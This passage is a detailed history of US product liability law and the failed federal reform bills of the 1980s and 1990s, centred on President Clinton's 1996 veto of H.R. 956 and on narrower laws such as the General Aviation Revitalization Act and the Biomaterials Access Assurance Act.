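# The failed federal product liability reforms of the 1990s and the preemption of state AI liability law

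## State product liability law and the federal bills before 1995

From the late 1970s onward, the United States Congress considered a series of product liability bills that would have set national rules in place of parts of state law on injuries from defective products. Most never reached a final vote. One, the Common Sense Product Liability Legal Reform Act of 1996 (H.R. 956, below "the 1996 Act"), passed both chambers in March 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it on May 2. Congress did enact narrower limits on injury suits, most of them for a single industry or kind of product. Since 2025, participants in the dispute over whether Congress should override state liability rules for artificial intelligence have cited the episode as a precedent.

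Product liability is the legal responsibility of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. In the United States it is mainly state law, made partly by judges and partly by legislatures. It belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which an injured person can sue for compensation.

### How a product suit works

A person hurt by a product usually sues the manufacturer, and often the seller too. Under negligence, the older theory, the injured person must prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every precaution.

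The landmark case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1963. According to *Products Liability* (2014), a Congressional Research Service overview, Greenman was using a power tool as a wood lathe, as its maker had intended and advertised, when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The court held the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, even though Greenman had not given the notice that a warranty claim required. It reasoned that the companies that put defective products on the market should bear the cost of injuries, rather than the injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves". In 1965 an influential restatement of tort law adopted strict liability for defective products, and most state courts soon followed.

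Courts sort product defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, such as a disposable lighter whose child-safety latch has fallen out. A design defect affects every unit in the product line. In one case, a worker hurt his hand in an industrial die changer that had no barrier guard, and the court asked whether the likelihood and gravity of such an injury outweighed the burden of preventing it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a hazard or how to avoid it. One smoke detector maker mentioned the danger of mounting the device in "dead air space", where smoke does not circulate, but only in a seven-page pamphlet of small print.

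According to the Congressional Research Service, many courts now keep strict liability for manufacturing defects but decide design and warning claims on something close to negligence, whatever they call it. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had already seen this pattern in 1989, when it examined verdicts in five states and found that almost three-quarters of awards rested on negligence, even where strict liability was available. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat and persistent opponent of the federal bills, cited that figure in his minority views in the Senate Commerce Committee's report *Product Liability Fairness Act* (1995), which also contains the fullest legislative history of the subject.

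A plaintiff who wins can recover economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages, and noneconomic damages for losses without a market price, such as pain and suffering. If the defendant's conduct was outrageous, the jury may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

When several companies are responsible for an injury, the state's rule for dividing the award among them can matter as much as the size of the award. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and finds a machine maker 80 percent responsible and a parts supplier 20 percent, but the machine maker is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole $1 million from the supplier. Under several liability, the supplier owes only $200,000, and the injured person goes without the other $800,000.

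States also set deadlines for suing. A statute of limitations typically gives the injured person a couple of years from the injury or its discovery. A statute of repose runs from the product's first delivery, regardless of when the injury occurs. In *Products Liability*, an earlier Congressional Research Service brief, Cohen (1987) counted over 20 states that had recently enacted statutes of repose, often with a ten-year period. Manufacturers liked them because they ended liability for old machines. Consumer groups objected that they could bar a claim before anyone was hurt.

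### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress can override any of these rules through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state rule, including one that judges made in deciding injury cases.

A federal rule can set a floor, which states may exceed in protecting injured people, or a ceiling, which they may not. Federal product safety standards have usually been floors. As Cohen explained in 1987, a manufacturer that met a government standard could generally still lose a state suit, because such standards were "only minimums". Federal law sets a ceiling for medical devices by forbidding state safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied that clause to bar a New York claim over the design,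 labeling and manufacture of a catheter. In the 1980s, manufacturers sought, among other things, to make compliance with government standards a defense, which would have turned many floors into something like ceilings.

### The insurance problem and the model act

The federal campaign for product liability reform grew out of the cost of liability insurance. In 1976 the Ford administration set up a Federal Interagency Task Force on Product Liability under the Commerce Department, which published its final report on November 1, 1977. The task force rejected the claim by insurers and industry that there was an insurance crisis, but found that premiums had risen dramatically since 1974 and that some small firms had trouble getting adequate coverage. It gave three main causes: irrational premium setting by insurers, products that were less safe than current technology allowed, and uncertainty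 in how personal injury litigation was conducted.

Only the third of these, legal uncertainty, is a complaint about the law. The first, insurers' ratemaking, was also a serious matter. A 1979 background paper by the Nevada Legislature put it first on its own list and described premiums as "best estimates" resting on subjective judgments of risk. Yet the campaign for federal legislation focused mainly on legal uncertainty. Schwartz and Behrens (1996) emphasize that finding in their account of the task force in *The Road to Federal Product Liability Reform*. Victor Schwartz had chaired the task force and drafted its model law, and by 1996 he and Mark Behrens were counsel to the main business coalition for a federal statute. In 1980, while still in government, Schwartz had written to a senator that "no one has ever demonstrated" a link between the premium increases and the number or size of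 claims.

Federal policy then addressed both insurance and liability law. A 1978 tax law let firms carry product liability losses back ten years instead of three, and the Product Liability Risk Retention Act of 1981 let businesses pool their risks in self-insurance groups, overriding the state insurance regulations that had made such groups impractical. The Commerce Department published a Model Uniform Product Liability Act, in draft in January 1979 and in final form that October. It was meant for the state legislatures, but Representative John LaFalce introduced both versions in Congress, as H.R. 1676 and H.R. 5976. Both got hearings and went no further. The model act was intended to make state laws uniform, but the roughly nine states that drew on it, by Schwartz and Behrens's count, each took only the parts they liked, which made state laws more varied.

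Premiums jumped again in the mid-1980s. In October 1985, Attorney General Edwin Meese formed a Tort Policy Working Group from ten agencies and the White House, and its February 1986 report was much bolder than the task force's. *Products Liability* (Cohen 2003) summarizes the group's eight recommendations, which included abolishing joint and several liability, capping noneconomic damages at $100,000, and limiting lawyers' contingent fees (a percentage of the winnings) to 25 percent of the first $100,000. The group also proposed ending the collateral source rule, under which a defendant gets no credit for what the victim's own health insurance has paid.

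Hollings explained the same price jump differently. He argued that insurers had cut premiums when interest rates were high, to bring in cash to invest, and had to raise them to cover their losses when interest rates fell. He pointed to Florida, which in 1986 abolished joint and several liability, capped noneconomic damages at $450,000 and limited punitive damages. The state then required insurers to report the effect on their insurance rates, and Aetna put the effect of each change at zero. This was one insurer's filing soon after the law changed, so it is not enough to establish whether such limits lower premiums in the long run, but it is evidence against any promise of quick relief.

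### The bills from 1981 to 1994

Senator Robert Kasten, a Wisconsin Republican, began the sustained effort to pass a federal product liability law in late 1981. The Senate Commerce Committee's legislative history is the source for the votes below and for where each bill stalled.

| Congress | Bill and lead sponsors | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 97th (1981–82) | S. 2631, Kasten | Committee approved it; no Senate action |
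| 98th (1983–84) | S. 44, Kasten | Committee approved it; no Senate action |
| 99th (1985–86) | S. 100, Kasten | Committee tied 8–8 on May 16, 1985 |
| 99th (1985–86) | S. 2760, from a draft by John Danforth | Senate voted 84–13 to take it up on September 25, 1986, then put it aside |
| 100th (1987–88) | H.R. 1115, Bill Richardson and Thomas Luken | House Energy and Commerce approved it 30–12; House Judiciary did not act |
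| 101st (1989–90) | S. 1400, Kasten | Committee approved it 13–7; no Senate action |
| 102nd (1991–92) | S. 640, Kasten | Filibuster: cloture failed 57–39 and 58–38 in September 1992 |
| 103rd (1993–94) | S. 687, Jay Rockefeller and Slade Gorton | Filibuster: cloture failed 54–44 on June 28 and 57–41 on June 29, 1994 |

The bills changed considerably over these years. S. 100 would have replaced state law with uniform federal standards of liability for defective products. In the spring of 1985, before the committee voted on it, Senators Christopher Dodd and Slade Gorton each proposed a substitute that would have let injured people collect a limited sum more quickly. After the tie vote, Danforth, the committee's chairman, included a version of that idea in S. 2760 as an expedited settlement system. Kasten meanwhile rewrote S. 100 based on the Meese group's recommendations. In the House, H.R.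 1115 would have set federal liability standards by amending the Consumer Product Safety Act, and a rival bill, H.R. 430, would have made negligence the only test for design and warning claims.

By 1993 the Senate's proposal was narrower. The first version of S. 687, the *Product Liability Fairness Act*, covered expedited judgments, the liability of sellers, punitive damages, time limits and several liability for noneconomic damages. Its table of contents lists no uniform test for when a manufacturer's product is defective, the central question in most product suits. A West Virginia Democrat and a Washington Republican had replaced Kasten as sponsors.

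Nearly all the federal bills were stopped in the House Judiciary Committee or on the Senate floor. According to *Product Liability Law in the Federal Arena* (1996), a law review article in favor of federal legislation, the committee's chairmen from 1980 to 1994, Peter Rodino and Jack Brooks, refused to hold any hearings. In the Senate, a minority can hold up a bill by extended debate, called a filibuster, unless 60 senators vote for cloture, which ends the debate. Supporters fell two votes short of cloture in 1992 and three short in 1994. They had a clear majority both times, but Schwartz and Behrens note that much of the Senate's leadership opposed them in both votes. Kasten had also tried to attach the 1992 bill to a voter registration measure, and lost 53–45.

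Many states passed their own reforms without waiting for Congress. They limited suits against sellers, capped noneconomic or punitive damages, required stronger proof before a jury could award punitive damages, or cut back joint and several liability. Hollings counted 46 states that had passed some tort measure since 1983. He took this as evidence that the states were the right ones to handle the problem, but the bills' supporters thought it made the law vary even more from state to state.

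### The argument over uniformity

The main argument for a federal law was that manufacturers sell goods nationally, but each state sets its own liability rules. According to a 1977 census survey that the Senate Commerce Committee relied on, over 70 percent of the goods made in an average state were shipped elsewhere for sale. A state that limits liability therefore does little for its own manufacturers, who can still be sued under the law of every other state where their products end up. The Heritage Foundation's *An Rx for the Product Liability Epidemic* called this a classic example of the problem the Constitution's Commerce Clause was written to fix.

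West Virginia's highest court made a blunter version of this argument in *Blankenship v. General Motors* (1991), where it called generous rules for plaintiffs "simple self-defense" for a small state that could not control national law. The logic is that a state's own injured residents collect the awards, while most of the cost falls on companies and customers elsewhere. If every state reasons this way, the rules will drift toward plaintiffs even if no state thinks the result sensible, and only Congress can stop the drift. But the 46 states on Hollings's list had mostly been moving toward defendants.

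Supporters of a federal law included manufacturers, their insurers and the National Governors' Association, which opposed preemption in 1982 but reversed itself unanimously by 1986. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a states'-rights group of state legislators, also backed a federal law. The National Conference of State Legislatures, the state chief justices, consumer groups and the trial lawyers opposed one. The legislatures' conference proposed that Congress preempt state law only with proof that differences among state laws significantly impede commerce and that the particular bill is the only way to solve the problem.

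The evidence on that point was thin. In a 1988 survey of chief executives by the Conference Board, a business research group, 36 percent of firms said that liability experience had led them to drop product lines. In the board's 1987 survey of corporate risk managers, two-thirds put the cost of product liability at 1 percent or less of final prices. Neither survey separated the burden of differing state laws from the burden of liability itself, and a uniform law addresses only the former.

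Theodore Eisenberg, a Cornell law professor, told the committee that state product law keeps changing and that Congress might "freeze the law with the wrong set of rules". Hollings added that the bills were not really uniform. The 1995 Senate bill, a forerunner of the 1996 Act, would have restricted punitive damages in states that allowed them without restoring them in states that did not. This is one-way preemption, which displaces state rules that favor one side of a lawsuit and leaves in place those that favor the other.

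The Congressional Research Service made a more technical objection that would apply even to an evenhanded bill. In its view, a federal statute could make numbers and dates uniform, such as the deadline for suing, but would bring much less uniformity to judgments about whether a company's conduct warranted punitive damages. Every state and federal court would interpret a national standard of conduct for itself until the Supreme Court ruled, and juries would continue to apply it differently after that. Eisenberg thought predictability might even fall for a time, because a dozen federal appeals courts would join the states in making product law and state courts might not consider themselves bound by the federal courts' interpretations.

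## The 1996 Act and President Clinton's veto

### From the House bill to the conference report

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and the liability bill they brought to the House floor the next spring covered much more than products. H.R. 956 began as Congress's *Common Sense Product Liability and Legal Reform Act of 1995* (1995). It would have capped punitive damages in civil suits generally and made each defendant in any civil suit liable for only its own share of noneconomic damages. It would have limited noneconomic damages to $250,000 for patients suing over medical care or medical products. Makers of drugs and devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would mostly have been exempt from punitive damages. The House passed the bill 265–161 on March 10, 1995, with 45 Democrats in favor, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 229*.

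The Senate passed a much narrower version that May, limited to product suits. Even so, the limits on punitive damages only narrowly survived. On May 3, senators voted 51–49 to set aside an amendment to strike them (Voteview, *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 145*).

Reconciling the two versions took ten months. In the Senate debate of March 21, 1996, Jay Rockefeller, the bill's lead Democrat, said it took that long because the House had been slow to believe that the Senate would go no further (*Commonsense Product Liability Legal Reform Act of 1996*, Congressional Record, 1996). It was "a matter of mathematics," he said, because ending a filibuster took 60 votes and supporters had got exactly 60 the day before.

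| | House bill, March 1995 | Senate bill, May 1995 | Final Act, March 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits covered by the damage limits | Civil suits generally | Product suits | Product suits |
| Cap on punitive damages | $250,000 or 3 times economic loss, whichever is greater | $250,000 or 2 times all compensatory damages, whichever is greater; a judge may exceed it | Same as Senate |
| Noneconomic damages | Several liability; $250,000 cap in health care suits | Several liability; no cap | Same as Senate |
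| Statute of repose | 15 years, most products | 20 years, durable goods in the workplace | 15 years, durable goods |
| FDA approval | Rules out most punitive damages | No such rule | No such rule |

No House Democrat signed the conference report, *Common Sense Product Liability Legal Reform Act of 1996* (House of Representatives, 1996). John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had long favored a federal law, later complained of a "closed and secretive undertaking" that gave the White House no chance to discuss its concerns (Congressional Record, May 9, 1996).

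The Senate agreed to the report on March 21 by 59–40, with 12 Democrats in favor. The House followed on March 29 by 259–158, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 976*. Both votes fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which Clinton had already promised on March 16 in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Product Liability Legislation* (1996).

### What the Act would have changed

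Section 102(b) of the final text, Congress's *Common Sense Product Liability Legal Reform Act of 1996* (1996), displaced state law only on issues that the Act covered. It left "any standard of liability applicable to a manufacturer" to existing law, in practice mainly state law. Each state would still have decided whether to judge the design of a power saw by strict liability or by negligence. Section 102(c) included a savings clause (a list of the laws that a preemptive federal statute leaves in force), which protected suits over environmental cleanup.

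Section 302 ruled out a federal cause of action by barring federal trial courts from hearing a case merely because the Act applied to it. Injured people would still have brought state-law claims, usually in state courts, which would have applied the federal limits. Section 301 made each federal appeals court's interpretation of the Act binding on state courts in its region. This partly addressed Eisenberg's concern about state courts, though appeals courts in different regions could still have disagreed.

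Under section 103, retailers, distributors and rental companies would have been liable only for their own carelessness, a breach of their own express warranty, or intentional wrongdoing. If the injured person could not bring the manufacturer into court or collect a judgment from it, the seller would have been liable as if it were the manufacturer. Any defendant would have had a complete defense if the claimant was drunk or on illegal drugs and, as a result, more than half responsible for the accident.

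Section 106 gave an injured person two years to sue after they discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. It also set a 15-year statute of repose for durable goods, which ran from delivery to the first buyer. The statute of repose did not apply to toxic harm or to vehicles that mainly carry paying passengers, and a written safety warranty longer than 15 years extended it.

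Punitive damages, under section 108, required "clear and convincing evidence" that the defendant had shown "conscious, flagrant indifference to the rights or safety of others". That is a heavier burden than the usual civil test of more likely than not. The Act then limited the amount. With E for economic and N for noneconomic damages, the most a jury's punitive award could yield was:

maximum = the greater of $250,000 and 2 × (E + N)

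For a business with fewer than 25 full-time employees, or an individual worth $500,000 or less, the limit was the *lesser* of the two figures. A judge could exceed the limit against larger defendants, up to the jury's original award, after finding that the capped amount would not adequately punish or deter egregious conduct. The judge had to weigh eight factors, including the profit from the misconduct and any concealment of it, and give written reasons. The jury would not have known about the cap.

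Rockefeller denied that this was a cap, since a judge could restore the whole award. Howell Heflin, an Alabama Democrat, pointed out that it was one for small firms, because they could never owe more than $250,000.

Title II would have protected biomaterials suppliers, the companies that sell raw materials and component parts for medical implants. A supplier would have been liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the contract or specifications. It could have asked for dismissal early, before the injured person gained broad access to its records.

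Section 110 changed who bears the loss when one wrongdoer cannot pay. Suppose a defective machine causes $200,000 in economic losses and $800,000 in noneconomic losses. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to a manufacturer that is bankrupt and 40 percent to one that is solvent. Under full joint and several liability, the solvent firm pays the entire $1,000,000. Under section 110, in a state that keeps joint liability for economic losses, it pays all $200,000 of those but only 40 percent of the $800,000:

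$200,000 + $320,000 = $520,000

The victim goes without the other $480,000. The effect of the Act would have depended on the state's existing rule:

| State's existing rule | Solvent firm pays without the Act | Solvent firm pays under the Act | Victim's loss under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability for all damages | $1,000,000 | $520,000 | $480,000 |
| Joint liability for economic damages only | $520,000 | $520,000 | $480,000 |
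| Several liability for all damages | $400,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |

Rockefeller counted 12 states that had abolished joint liability altogether and two, California and Nebraska, that had abolished it for noneconomic damages. The Act would have left those rules in place. The conference managers, the members who negotiated the final text, wrote that they meant stricter state limits on joint liability to stand. The victim might have been better off if there was a solvent retailer, because section 103 would have made the retailer liable in place of the bankrupt manufacturer.

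### The one-way street

Clinton vetoed the bill on May 2, 1996. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Product Liability Legislation* (1996), he wrote that some federal action was proper "because no one State can alleviate nationwide problems in the tort system", and that he would gladly have signed a limited and balanced bill. His general objection was that this bill generally displaced state law only where that law favored consumers, and deferred to it where it favored manufacturers and sellers. He called this a "one-way street of federalism". Hollings had made the same complaint about one-way preemption in the 1995 Senate bill.

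Section 106(b)(2) is the clearest example. It would have preserved any state statute of repose shorter than 15 years and imposed a 15-year one on states that had none, such as Massachusetts. Henry Hyde, the Illinois Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, defended the 15-year period by saying that all 21 states with such statutes had chosen 15 years or less. If he was right, the federal period would not have lengthened any of theirs, and its main effect would have been to impose a deadline on states that had chosen not to have one.

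The managers' reasons were hard to reconcile. They justified the two-year limitation by saying that variation among states caused "confusion and uncertainty" for manufacturers. Yet they wanted states to "remain free" to set repose periods below 15 years because shorter periods also helped American companies compete, a reason that supports less liability but not uniformity.

Rockefeller called the one-way charge "a real red herring", and the two-year limitation supports him. It would have lengthened the time to sue in states with stricter limits, such as Virginia, and shortened it in states with more generous ones. His other main example, that the Act would have made punitive damages easier to win in Colorado and Maryland, is weaker. Those states required proof beyond a reasonable doubt or of actual malice, but section 108 preserved any state law that "would further limit the award of punitive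 damages", and a heavier burden of proof appears to be such a limit. Clinton's description therefore fits the rules on repose, punitive damages and joint liability, though not the whole Act. Hyde also relied on the general case for uniformity in a national market, but that case supports rules that bind every state alike, and those three rules did not.

### Joint liability, punitive damages and implants

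The first specific provision Clinton objected to ended joint liability for noneconomic damages. He argued that makers of defective products often go bankrupt, and that the other wrongdoers, not the victim, should cover an insolvent company's share. The change would also hurt children, the elderly, the poor and women without paid work the most, because their losses are mostly noneconomic. In the worked example, if the $1,000,000 consisted of $800,000 in lost earnings and medical costs and $200,000 for pain and suffering, the victim would lose $120,000 instead of $480,000.

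Rockefeller replied that California had used the same rule since a 1986 ballot initiative, with "absolutely no showing" that it discriminated against any group. He cited a California trial attorney's testimony that the law was fair, which is weak evidence about how awards differ between groups. Slade Gorton, the bill's lead Republican, correctly stressed that the Act did not limit what a jury could award for actual losses, but Clinton's objection was about collecting the award.

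Clinton's second objection was that capping punitive damages would make them a weaker deterrent. The bill let judges exceed the cap, but this did not satisfy him because the conference managers had written that they expected such awards to be "very limited indeed". Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, gave the Senate an example from the 1970s. After six babies strangled in one company's cribs, the company stopped selling the cribs but refused to warn existing owners. According to Boxer, it warned them only after a jury awarded $475,000 in punitive damages over another child.

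Gorton thought punitive damages had no place in civil law. He argued that even the criminal code sets a maximum penalty for every crime, while juries in most states could punish a company without limit, and repeatedly for the same product. Rockefeller said that senior White House officials had endorsed letting judges exceed the cap on punitive damages, and that the Justice Department had helped make the provision more secure against constitutional challenge.

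Both sides also argued over how often juries awarded punitive damages. Sheila Jackson-Lee, a Texas Democrat, cited a study that found an average of 14 such awards a year in product cases over two decades. Opponents of the bill inferred that there was no crisis. Hyde answered that the mere possibility of a huge award forced companies into unjustified settlements, which would not appear in a count of verdicts. His argument is plausible, but it needed evidence about settlements, and the supporters' speeches relied mostly on estimates of total litigation costs.

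Clinton's third objection concerned implants. He called title II "a laudable attempt" to secure the supply of materials, but he wanted no protection for a supplier that knew or should have known its material would cause injury once implanted. George Gekas, a Pennsylvania Republican, replied that the veto endangered about 100 types of device used by some 8 million Americans. Gorton told the Senate about Tara Ransom, an Arizona girl who depended on a silicone shunt to drain fluid from her brain. Hollings said his office had called the FDA and learned there was no supply problem, and he named two companies that still sold the silicone.

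Supporters similarly claimed that liability costs were driving products in general off the market. Gorton said that the number of football helmet makers had fallen from 20 to 2, and that one manufacturer had raised the price of a childhood vaccine from $2.80 a dose in 1986 to $11.40 in 1987 to pay for lawsuits. These cases suggest that liability was expensive, but they do not establish that the Act would have brought the products back, because it left the states' tests for a defective product unchanged. The argument was strongest for implant materials. Congress found that courts had "very rarely" held the suppliers liable, but that defending a suit cost far more than the sales were worth. Early dismissal directly addressed that problem, and Clinton's objection to title II concerned its exceptions.

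### The changes made in conference

Clinton also accused the conference committee of taking "several steps backward" from the Senate bill. Rockefeller answered with a list that marked almost every provision "same as Senate bill", and he acknowledged the statute of repose as the main exception. The list did not answer Clinton's objections on joint liability, punitive damages and implants, because he had opposed those provisions in the Senate bill as well. It was relevant only to the changes the conference had made.

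One of Clinton's objections concerned negligent entrustment, a claim against someone who carelessly supplies a dangerous thing to a person unfit to have it. Clinton feared that the damage limits would protect a dealer who knowingly sold a gun to a felon, or a bar that served an obvious drunk. Section 103(d) exempted negligent entrustment suits from "the provisions of this section", but section 103 contained only the rules for sellers, and the limits on damages were in sections 108 and 110. Gorton read the exemption aloud to prove that the fear was "pure nonsense", but its wording was what had raised the doubt. Rockefeller had a better answer, that the Act covered only harm "caused by a product" and not harm from its use by someone else. Clinton did not read the text that way, and thought that a drunk driver's victim should not have to argue the point in court.

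The conferees had also dropped a clause that paused the two-year limitations period while a manufacturer's bankruptcy blocked suits against it. Clinton warned that some victims would lose valid claims. Rockefeller replied that bankruptcy law already dealt with the problem, and section 102(c), which preserved other federal law, supports his argument.

Clinton objected to cutting the statute of repose from 20 years to 15 and to extending it to more goods, including handguns. Rockefeller insisted that it still covered only workplace goods. The bill's definition of a durable good was ambiguous. It described a good that lasts three or more years, "or" one that qualifies for tax depreciation, "and which is" used in business. If the business requirement applied only to depreciable goods, the statute would also have covered household products.

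Jackson-Lee described a farmer who died in 1990 when a tractor bought in 1966 rolled over. She also mentioned two women disabled when an old elevator fell. Hyde replied that anyone hurt in an elevator could sue the building for negligence. That answer works for the elevator, because someone else was responsible for maintaining it, but it doesn't help the family of a farmer who owned the tractor.

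### The override vote

Many supporters of the bill attributed the veto to campaign money. Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader and Clinton's Republican opponent in that year's election, accused the president of siding with trial lawyers, as did Tom Bliley, the House Commerce Committee chairman. Rockefeller blamed "special interests and raw political considerations in the White House". John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, responded that political committees of corporations and groups favoring tort reform had given nearly $62 million between 1989 and 1994, compared with $5.8 million from trial lawyers. Dingell, who supported the bill, thought such accusations demeaned whoever made them.

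The House failed to override the veto on May 9, 1996. The Congressional Record gives the vote as 258–163, with 13 members not voting. An override required two-thirds of the 421 votes cast, or 281, so supporters fell 23 short. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 162*, 225 Republicans and 33 Democrats voted to override, and only five Republicans voted to sustain the veto. Even if those five had switched, supporters would have needed 18 more Democrats. Because the override failed in the House, the Senate did not vote on it.

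## The later general bills and the narrower laws that passed, 1994 to 2005

### S. 648 and the White House review

Slade Gorton tried again in the next Congress with S. 648. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 11–9 on May 1, 1997, with every Democrat opposed. Jay Rockefeller, who had led the Democratic supporters in 1996, voted no. Passing a bill "doesn't make much difference if the president doesn't sign it," he explained, according to Business Insurance's *Product liability bill loses key support* (1997).

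Gorton had addressed some of the objections Clinton raised in his veto. His bill paused the two-year deadline for suing while a manufacturer's bankruptcy blocked the suit. It also set an 18-year statute of repose that replaced every state's period, even shorter ones. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia then had fixed periods of 5 to 15 years, so their residents would have gained time. States with no statute of repose would still have had to adopt one. But the bill kept several liability for noneconomic damages and the cap on punitive damages, which Clinton's advisers considered his two major objections.

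Gene Sperling, Clinton's economic policy adviser, set out the advisers' assessment in his *Draft product liability memo* (1997), which he circulated to senior officials on July 2. An interagency group had spent eight weeks studying product liability and had asked business for evidence that litigation was holding back innovation. It received only anecdotes, all involving pharmaceuticals and related products, though the bill covered almost every kind of product. Some of the economic advisers still suspected that liability deterred useful products. But the economic and legal advisers agreed that any federal law should bind every state alike and that one-way preemption was unjustified.

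Business groups would not accept that condition. Seven states generally prohibited punitive damages in 1997, and 13 had replaced joint liability with several liability for all damages. Business representatives told the White House that overriding those state rules would be "totally unacceptable". The advisers concluded that on these two issues manufacturers cared more about limiting liability than about uniformity. They were also skeptical of the consumer groups, which demanded fully uniform rules in this case but usually wanted federal consumer protection standards to set only a minimum for states. Sperling's draft raised the possibility that the groups were using the demand to block any bill.

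The interagency group also drafted compromises on joint liability. Under one, a defendant less than 30 percent at fault would pay at most twice its share of the noneconomic damages, unless the victim needed more to recover half of those damages. If the damages were $800,000 and the only solvent defendant were 20 percent at fault, that defendant would owe $800,000 under joint liability and $160,000 under S. 648. Under the compromise it would owe $400,000, because twice its share would be $320,000, which is less than half the damages.

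### The 1998 compromise

Clinton's staff and Rockefeller agreed on a simpler approach, leaving joint liability to the states. Rockefeller submitted the agreed text as a substitute for S. 648 on October 24, 1997. The version in the Congressional Record fixed two drafting problems in the 1996 Act. It exempted negligent entrustment suits from all the product liability rules, including the limits on damages. It also limited the definition of durable goods to those used in business or for a similar purpose, so the statute of repose could not reach ordinary household products. The substitute also excluded suits over tobacco and breast implants, and suits against bars for serving drunk customers.

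The damage limits had narrowed too. The 1996 Act's cap on punitive damages against small defendants remained, but there was no longer a cap for larger ones. Business Insurance's *Politics endanger product law reform* (1998) reports that the cap covered individuals with a net worth under $500,000 and businesses with fewer than 26 employees and no more than $5 million in revenue. The 18-year statute of repose applied only to workplace goods, and only if the injured person could get workers' compensation.

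Consumer groups opposed even this version. Joan Claybrook (1998), the president of Public Citizen, said it would "broadly preempt products liability standards in all 50 states". Her description fit the rules for sellers and punitive damages, but the bill still let the states decide when a manufacturer's product was defective. Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, wrote to Clinton on June 24, 1998, that the bill still contained one-way preemption and lacked empirical support. In the draft reply, part of the White House's *Product Liability Legislation Letter* (1998), Clinton promised to sign the bill if it reached him "in precisely the form to which I have agreed". If Gephardt had read the bill correctly, Clinton was willing to accept some one-way preemption once the limits were small.

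The bill never reached Clinton. The Senate voted 71–24 on July 7 to take it up, but two days later a cloture motion got 51 votes, nine short of the 60 it needed. Rockefeller himself refused to vote for cloture because he wanted time for more amendments. Many Democrats hoped to attach health care legislation, and some wanted to keep gun manufacturers from benefiting from the punitive damages cap. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had added protection for more suppliers of medical materials, which the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, said undid the deal with the White House.

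Victor Schwartz, still counsel to the business coalition, told Business Insurance that the bill had met "a political freight train" unrelated to its merits. He had an interest in saying so, but Rockefeller's vote supports his explanation. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, saw the outcome as a victory for state law. The compromise may also have lacked enthusiastic supporters. Lott said that he and other conservatives wanted more, but that "this is all that was achievable" (Los Angeles Times, *Small-Business Liability Bill Reaches Senate*).

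### Implant materials

In August 1998 Congress enacted one part of the bill separately as the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The law gives suppliers of implant materials and parts much the same protection that title II of the 1996 Act would have given them. The states kept their rules for suits against implant makers, and the law does not cover claims over silicone gel breast implants.

In *Biomaterials*, a 1996 memo from the White House science office, Rachel Levinson reported that DuPont was phasing out the use of Teflon in implants. Hollings disputed that year that there was a shortage of implant materials, but by 1998 the White House accepted that there was one.

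Negotiators also met Clinton's objection about careless suppliers. A supplier could leave the case early, but the court could bring it back after a final judgment against the manufacturer if the supplier's negligence had helped cause the harm. An earlier draft had required clear and convincing evidence of that negligence. Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff dropped the requirement, which the White House (1998) had considered too restrictive.

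The White House refused Lott's request to extend the protection to intravenous equipment and catheters. Baxter, which made such equipment, was worried about one of its material suppliers. But no one had sued that supplier, and Baxter could have retooled to use another company's material. White House staff saw neither the litigation threat nor the shortage that justified protection for implants. Lott's floor amendment in July revived the dispute.

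The implant provisions are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the 1997 compromise used the same implant language as a separate Lieberman bill. Similar provisions failed in July as part of a general bill and passed alone in August, under the same Congress and president. This suggests that the general bill's breadth was a serious obstacle, partly because it attracted amendments on unrelated subjects.

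### Small aircraft

Congress had passed a narrow law before the veto. The General Aviation Revitalization Act, which Clinton signed on August 17, 1994, gave the makers of small aircraft a statute of repose of 18 years. It covers planes that have at most 19 seats and do not fly scheduled routes. If a 1980 plane crashed in 1999 because of its original wing design, the pilot's family could not sue the manufacturer, but it could still sue a careless mechanic. A replacement part gets its own 18 years, so the maker of a fuel pump installed in the plane's fifteenth year can be sued over the pump until the thirty-third.

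The limit does not apply to people hurt on the ground, patients on emergency medical flights, or cases in which the manufacturer hid a safety problem from federal regulators. Within the 18 years, state law determines whether the plane was defective and how much the victim can recover. The Act overrides state law only where state law would allow a later suit, so a state can keep a shorter period. Clinton rejected this kind of one-way preemption two years later.

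The law's supporters hoped to revive an industry in steep decline. Cessna had stopped building small piston-engine planes in 1986 and resumed after the Act passed. Manufacturers told the White House that the Act had made them more willing to build planes. They also said it had made owners and mechanics more careful, because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay for an accident. Sperling reported both as the manufacturers' claims, and the first is hard to test because the whole economy was booming.

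The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later tested the manufacturers' second claim, about safety. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) studied what happened when individual planes passed the 18-year limit. The probability of an accident fell, and the behavior of pilots and owners also suggested greater care. This is good evidence for the claim, at least for a product whose users have a lot of control over the risk. It does not show whether the gain was worth the compensation that the families of later crash victims lost.

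### The Y2K Act

The Y2K Act of 1999 limited lawsuits over date-related computer failures. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Businesses expected many lawsuits over the resulting failures, so Congress passed the limits in advance. The Act covered failures that occurred before January 1, 2003.

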